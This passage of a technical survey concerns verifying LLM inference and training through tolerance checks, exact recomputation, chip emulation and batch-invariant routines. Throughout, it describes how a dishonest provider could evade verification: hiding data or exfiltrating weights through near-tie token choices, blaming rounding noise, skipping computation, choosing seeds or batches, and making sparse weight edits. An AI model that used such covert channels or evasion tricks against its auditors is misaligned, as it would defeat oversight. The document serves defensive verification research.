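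More data can't expose a prover whose deviations have exactly the same distribution as honest noise. Such a prover can't run a model that needs much less compute, because that would change the distribution, but it can choose which token to output at some near-ties. If honest runs differ from the verifier's at 1% of positions, the prover has about ten such choices in a text of 1,000 tokens. The verifier might notice if these choices all served one purpose, such as favouring a certain product, but it would have to know which purpose to look for.

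### Noise as an excuse

Honest variation also leaves room to hide information in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used seeded checks to reduce the information a compromised server could hide in Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft of a model's weights more than 200-fold. Some capacity remains because more than one token is acceptable at some positions. The limit depends on a trusted verification server, secure logs and audits that the attacker can't predict.

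Cankaya replies that statistical checks of this kind can limit what a covert adversary hides but can't reduce it to zero, and that the adversary can still blame rounding noise. This is plainly right for deviations within the tolerance. The prover doesn't even need an excuse for them, because the verifier has agreed in advance to accept them. A tighter tolerance reduces what the prover can do within it, but the verifier still accepts any deviation that falls inside.

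When a discrepancy exceeds the tolerance, the prover has to explain it, and innocent explanations are common. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two had high scores, probably in large part because they used an older template for formatting conversations. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the company's models from choosing the most likely tokens. A dishonest provider could claim either kind of mistake, and no tolerance, however tight, would prove that it was lying.

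A loosely calibrated threshold makes tampering even easier to deny. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simple calibration method, which is to run the model with an 8-bit cache and treat the resulting differences as acceptable. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-bit cache changed about 3% of tokens, compared with about 1% for honest runs, so this threshold would allow about three times as many mismatches as honest runs produce. That may suit a customer who only wants to know whether a service is broadly as advertised, but it would be a poor choice against a covert adversary.

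If the prover has to name its hardware and software before the audit, the verifier can test a claim that they caused a discrepancy. Such a discrepancy should reappear when the same set-up repeats the same work, whereas one the prover introduced deliberately should not. A false claim could then go undetected only if the verifier can't reproduce the set-up or a relevant detail went unrecorded. With a complete record, the verifier can require bit-identical results, so the prover can't attribute a mismatch to rounding.

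## Exact recomputation: when it is needed and what it costs

A verifier who can reproduce a result bit for bit only has to compare two hashes, and needs no threshold or estimate of how much honest runs differ. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, whereas checking within a tolerance requires the numbers themselves or a fingerprint that preserves the distances between them.

### The difference between almost zero and zero

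Even a tolerance of one rounding step accepts far more results than a tolerance of zero. Suppose a verifier checks a vector of 4,096 bfloat16 activations and lets each number be one step too high or too low. It then accepts 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ different vectors, or about 10¹⁹⁵⁴, while an exact comparison accepts only one. A prover could use that freedom to hide about 800 bytes of information in a single stored vector.

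Liu and Tsai point out that, as a compromise, a verifier can accept a result if it exactly matches the output of any set-up on a short list. Ten permitted set-ups give a dishonest prover at most ten results to choose from. But the list must include the set-up that an honest prover used. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt one older compressed model in four ways, they got three different outputs, and the published file matched none of them.

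Unlike a tolerance check, comparing hashes doesn't show how far apart the underlying numbers are, so an unreported software update and a substituted model look the same. The verifier therefore needs a record of everything that affects rounding. Hashes of intermediate results also help, because they show where the two computations first differ.

### When a tolerance is not enough

Exact recomputation is most clearly needed when a harmful change is smaller than the numerical noise in an honest run, as Jin and colleagues found for activations in bfloat16. Float32 solves most of this problem, but tampering can still flip near-ties, so a verifier who must rule out those flips needs an exact match.

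Exact recomputation is also needed to catch sparse, targeted edits to weights. Liu and Tsai's edit to one token's embedding passed all their statistical tests, but it would change the file's hash. To catch the edit this way, the verifier has to recompute most or all of the file. The embedding fills about six of the file's 256-weight blocks, so a verifier who recomputed blocks at random would have to check about 32% of the file for a 90% chance of including at least one of them. An exact check shows conclusively whether a block was changed, but it doesn't help the verifier choose which blocks to check.

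Exactness also matters when a prover might hide information in a model's answers. The seeded checks of Rinberg and colleagues still left room for a small amount of hidden information. If the verifier can reproduce the logits exactly and knows the random seed and sampling settings, only one token is acceptable at each position. The prover must not choose the seed, because it could then try many and keep one that produced the message it wanted.

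The same problem arises with any other condition the prover controls. A prover could try several batch sizes, keep one whose rounding resolves a near-tie in the prover's favor, and report that batch size truthfully, so the replay would match. To prevent this, the verifier could have the prover follow a fixed rule for forming batches or use routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

### Proof systems that must never reject an honest run

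Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that it computed an answer correctly without revealing the model's weights or hidden instructions. But if an honest computation sometimes falls outside the tolerance, the provider can't produce a proof for that request. Whether a request fails depends on the hidden activations, so each failure leaks some information about them.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which describes a proof system for commercial language models, argues that even one failure in about a million requests is too many for strict secrecy. Someone who sends a million requests would have roughly a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

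Some earlier proof systems avoid rounding by proving an integer version of the model. The provider therefore proves a slightly different model from the one it runs, and the two can disagree on long texts and near-ties. FlashProve-Next instead checks the real floating-point computation against worst-case rounding bounds for each operation. An honest run cannot exceed these bounds if the chips and software follow the declared rounding rules. Such a proof system needs a false-rejection rate of zero, which it can achieve with either a wide enough tolerance or an exact match.

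Attention gives many earlier tokens very little weight, so a provider could cheat by skipping some of them and still stay within the wide tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, Song estimated that this could save 12–15% of the compute for texts of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. These are upper limits, which assume that the provider knows in advance which tokens it can skip and that the verifier sees only the outputs of attention. An exact comparison would expose any skipping that changed even one bit.

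The guarantee for honest providers also fails if the software doesn't follow the declared rules. With PyTorch's default settings, the matrix library kept some partial sums in bfloat16 instead of float32. In one test on Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two matrix products exceeded the bounds, by a factor of up to 31. With worst-case bounds, the verifier doesn't have to measure noise, but the provider still has to know exactly how its software rounds.

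### Replaying ordinary inference

Cankaya found that ordinary inference software is usually repeatable without any special settings. Repeated runs of two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave identical bits whenever the conditions were the same. To make such a replay possible, the prover has to record:

- the exact type of GPU;
- the weights, in the compressed format it used;
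- how it divided the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers;
- the versions of all the software involved, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at every forward pass, which is one run of the batch through the model.

If a single pass processes prompts for some requests while generating tokens for others, the record must also show each request's stage and text length.

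Most of these conditions stay the same while a service runs, and the batch size is only one integer per pass. In Cankaya's experiments, the text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so a verifier can replay one customer's request without seeing anyone else's conversation.

The list covers only what affects the arithmetic. To check the tokens as well as the logits, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

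The only source of truly unpredictable results was atomic addition, in which parallel parts of the GPU each add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of the additions varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for models with integer-compressed weights. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with a routine called Marlin, but not with the routine vLLM used when Cankaya turned Marlin off. A verifier can avoid the problem by excluding routines that use atomic addition.

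### When the original chip is unavailable

Software can imitate the rounding of the prover's chip on an ordinary processor. This answers the usual objection to exact recomputation, which is that the verifier may not have the prover's hardware. An inspector might examine records years later, after the provider has replaced its chips, or might be unable to obtain the same type.

*Hawkeye* does this for matrix multiplication on Nvidia's tensor cores. Different chips can give different results for the same calculation. In one example, four products add up to 0.002 in exact arithmetic. An A100 gives 0.0020, but an L40S gives 0 because it loses the two small terms when it adds them to much larger ones.

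To work out a chip's order of addition, Badash and colleagues made some terms in a sum very large, with signs set so that they cancelled, and made the rest tiny. If the chip adds the large terms together first, they cancel before the tiny ones are lost to rounding, and the total is the same as if the large terms were zero. Repeating this for every possible group of terms reveals which ones the chip combines first. Similar tests reveal its internal precision and rounding rules.

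With this information, they reproduced every bit of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix products they tested, for three Nvidia chip designs and three number formats. The provider has to say which GPU it used, but it doesn't have to change its software or slow down its service.

Cankaya extended emulation to the rest of the transformer. This required tables of the chips' own approximations to functions such as the exponential, one of which takes up 4 GB because it covers every possible 32-bit input. It also required copying the order in which the software splits and combines each sum. The emulator runs entirely on a CPU and had no mismatches in these tests on Qwen3-4B:

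| Part of the model | GPU types | Differing values |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block (matrix products between attention layers) | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | 0 |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | 0 of 71 million |
| Whole model, texts of 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | 0 |

These tests show that emulation is possible for a small but complete language model. The evidence is strongest for the feed-forward blocks, which Cankaya tested on all four GPU types, and weaker for attention and for the whole model on long texts.

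Proprietary software is harder to emulate than open-source software. The emulator matched CUTLASS, an open-source matrix library, in every configuration. Nvidia's proprietary library, cuBLAS, chooses among many routines according to the size of the matrices, so Cankaya first had to catalogue its choices. Even then, for a text of 100 tokens on the H100, the emulator got 37.9% of the values in one matrix product wrong because cuBLAS had picked an undocumented routine. The mismatch disappeared in tests with 250 tokens or more. Each new chip or library version may need similar work before a verifier can rely on emulation.

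Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Cankaya's emulator doesn't yet cover them, but Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic the emulator lacked. Repeated runs of several such models on GPUs also gave identical bits. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips, though other researchers have analysed AMD's matrix units in a similar way.

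### What it costs to replay a sample

Random sampling keeps the amount of computation needed for emulation manageable. Checking 3,200 sequences gives about a 96% chance of detecting a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. If each sequence has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, replaying them takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Cankaya calculates that about three server CPUs could do this in a day at ordinary speed, and suggests allowing at least ten times as many, or about 30, for the extra work of emulating each rounding. The tenfold allowance is an estimate, not a measured slowdown.

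Exact recomputation takes little computation compared with the service being checked. Before the allowance for emulation, it takes about 1/100,000 of the computation that Cankaya estimates for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models.

The verifier should also choose each of the 3,200 sequences separately, from as many batches as possible. Cankaya's example instead takes them from 50 batches of 64. If a prover falsified every sequence in 0.1% of its batches, a random 50 batches would include a false one only about 5% of the time. The verifier can check a sequence without replaying the rest of its batch, because only the batch's size and shape affect the rounding.

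Cankaya suggests that the prover limit storage by keeping a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token of a long text. Nearly all the earlier computation feeds into those activations, so a change almost anywhere would alter the hash. The exceptions are the final steps that turn earlier tokens' activations into logits, so the verifier has to recompute those logits and check the chosen tokens against them.

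### Reproducing compressed model files

Exact recomputation is easier for stored model files than for live answers, because the output is fixed and anyone can download it. But none of the 198 GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded enough information to meet their standard for reproducing a file, partly because the format has no place to record the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings. The weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the repositories, so most lacked only the build information.

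Seven of the eight target files matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, after two missing settings were supplied. One setting controls whether the processor rounds once when it calculates a × b + c, or twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference can change the scale that the software picks for a block of weights. In these tests, ARM processors, which Apple's computers use, rounded once by default, while recent x86 builds of the software rounded twice.

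One compiler option that forces two roundings made each of the four formats tested identical on both types of processor. It had no measurable effect on quality, as the usual measure of prediction error changed by only 0.06%. But as of September 2026, it wasn't the default in llama.cpp, the main program for making these files.

The other missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. A file's label, such as "Q4_K_M", names a general scheme, but the publisher may store some parts at higher precision. For one small model, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of 23 published versions from the label alone and all 23 once they used the actual precision of each part.

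The failures show how strict an exact match is. On ARM, only five of the eight files matched. Two of the failures came from all-zero blocks, which the two types of processor stored with different codes for the same value. The remaining file matched on neither processor. An older version of llama.cpp had tailored it to the publisher's machine, and Liu and Tsai could not match it with any of the six set-ups they tried.

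They also tried to recompute one publisher's calibration data, which the software uses to identify the most important weights. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, though the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. When they used the recomputed data to compress the model, 141 of its 335 tensors (arrays of weights) changed. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and commit to its hash.

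A verifier who doesn't know a setting can guess it. If one guess reproduces the file exactly, the result is as convincing as if the publisher had disclosed the setting, because a false file would practically never match by accident. If every guess fails, the verifier can't tell whether the file is false or the right setting wasn't among the guesses.

### Making answers independent of the batch

Instead of recording each batch size, a provider can use batch-invariant routines, which produce the same bits for a request whatever else the server is processing. Thinking Machines Lab tested such routines by sending the same question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token. With ordinary routines, it got 80 different answers. All of them shared the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight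 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 responses were identical.

An ordinary attention routine might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer groups when it is busy. A batch-invariant routine always uses groups of a fixed size, such as 256, with a smaller group at the end. This may leave some of the GPU idle when there are few requests.

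Estimates of the cost depend on the software and on what the researchers measured:

| Method | Test | Cost compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's routines | 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 62% more running time |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Two larger models on four H100 GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | The same two models | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
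| Detent | The same two models | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |

The roughly 20% loss that Cankaya cites for Thinking Machines Lab's routines applies to matrix multiplication alone. In the full test, the running time rose from 26 to 42 seconds, a 38% loss of throughput. The 42-second figure includes an improved attention routine, without which the test took 55 seconds, but the team had done little to optimize the routines overall. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, combined these routines with its existing methods for speeding up inference. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34%.

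The other three rows come from *Detent*, by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026). Their figures for the deterministic modes are much higher, partly because they tested some workloads at up to the ordinary server's maximum load. At that load, a slower server builds up a queue, so users wait much longer even if each step takes only a little more time. SGLang's deterministic mode, for instance, took 1.36 to 2 times as long per decoding step, but up to 6.34 times as long per token once waiting was included.

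Detent, by Xin and colleagues, reduced the slowdown by keeping more of the fast routines. Many of these are already batch-invariant, but the serving program switches between them, or changes their settings, as the batch grows. The deterministic modes prevent this by using one conservative routine for each operation. Detent instead finds the few values that trigger these changes and holds them constant. Three values were enough for attention in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

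The best values depend on the traffic, and using values tuned for a different kind of workload made inference up to about four times slower. Changing the values can also change the rounding, so a prover would have to commit to them, as it does to its software versions.

DeepSeek built batch invariance into its models, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For attention, the developers wrote one routine that uses a single processing unit of the GPU for each text and another that spreads a text over several units. Both routines add the numbers in the same order. The developers call the overhead of these attention routines negligible but give no figure. They also report that their matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases.

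A provider that needs exact answers for only some requests could instead use a system like LLM-42, which *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes. LLM-42 generates tokens with fast routines, checks them with deterministic ones and goes back if the results differ. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact answers.

Batch-invariant routines give the same results whatever the batch size, so a verifier can't use those results to detect extra, unreported requests that the provider slipped into the batch. Cankaya therefore suggests that a treaty might require routines whose results depend on the properties inspectors care about. Even ordinary routines don't always reveal the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, it stopped affecting the results when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

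### Reproducible training

Training is harder to reproduce than inference because it includes a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Common routines for this pass use atomic additions, so two runs can differ even on the same chip. DeepSeek's developers removed this source of variation by giving each part of the GPU its own space for partial sums and then adding the sums in a fixed order. They wanted repeatable runs mainly to find faults and trace sudden jumps in training error. Outsiders could also use this repeatability to audit training.

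Different types of chip can still produce different results even when each uses a fixed order of operations. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addresses this by rounding intermediate results more coarsely than the chips compute them. Most small differences then disappear, but a few values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU computes 1.2499 and another 1.2501, rounding to one decimal place gives 1.2 and 1.3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor follows that record.

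The method gave exact agreement between three types of Nvidia GPU on two training tasks. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. With coarser rounding, the auditor needed no corrections from the record, although coarse rounding could make some models less accurate.

Badash and colleagues point out that the record of rounding choices takes up a lot of storage. The record might also give a dishonest trainer some freedom, since the auditor has to accept rounding in either direction when a value is close enough to a boundary. An exact match that relies on the trainer's own choices is therefore weaker evidence than one that follows from a fixed rule.

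Emulating the trainer's chip would avoid both problems, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for a complete training step. Hawkeye reproduces the matrix products, which make up most of the computation, while Cankaya's emulator covers only inference. The verifier would also have to require routines without atomic additions and, because emulation takes a lot of compute, could probably check only a sample of steps.

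Developers have their own reason to make part of training exact. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses their probabilities to update the model, and rounding differences between the two can make training unstable. Xin and colleagues found that a trainer using ordinary software exactly matched the generator's probabilities for only 1% to 47.7% of tokens. With Detent, it matched them all, and each training step took at most 18% longer. A run that collapsed with the ordinary software stayed stable with Detent. If developers adopt exact arithmetic for this reason, verifiers could benefit from it with little extra overhead.

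For forged training records, requiring an exact match closes the numerical gap that Baluta and colleagues identified. A verifier still has to recompute the disputed step and rule out duplicates that would give the same update.

### Limits of an exact match

An exact match proves that the declared inputs and procedure give the declared result, but not that the inputs were safe. The compression attack of Egashira and colleagues showed this for weights. Liu and Tsai note that the same applies to calibration data, because a hash shows which data the publisher used but not whether the publisher chose it to weaken the model. The verifier has to examine the weights and data by other means, such as testing the model's behaviour or investigating where the data came from.

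A match also gives no evidence about work the prover left out of its records. A provider could report every customer request accurately while training an undeclared model on other machines. Detecting that requires other evidence, such as counts of the provider's chips, measurements of their power use or monitoring of its network traffic.

Szász and colleagues showed that a property verified in one numerical environment may not hold in another, so even a sound safety test covers only the arithmetic it was run in. The verifier should therefore run its safety tests on the same chip type, software and number format that the provider uses, or on an emulator that reproduces them exactly.
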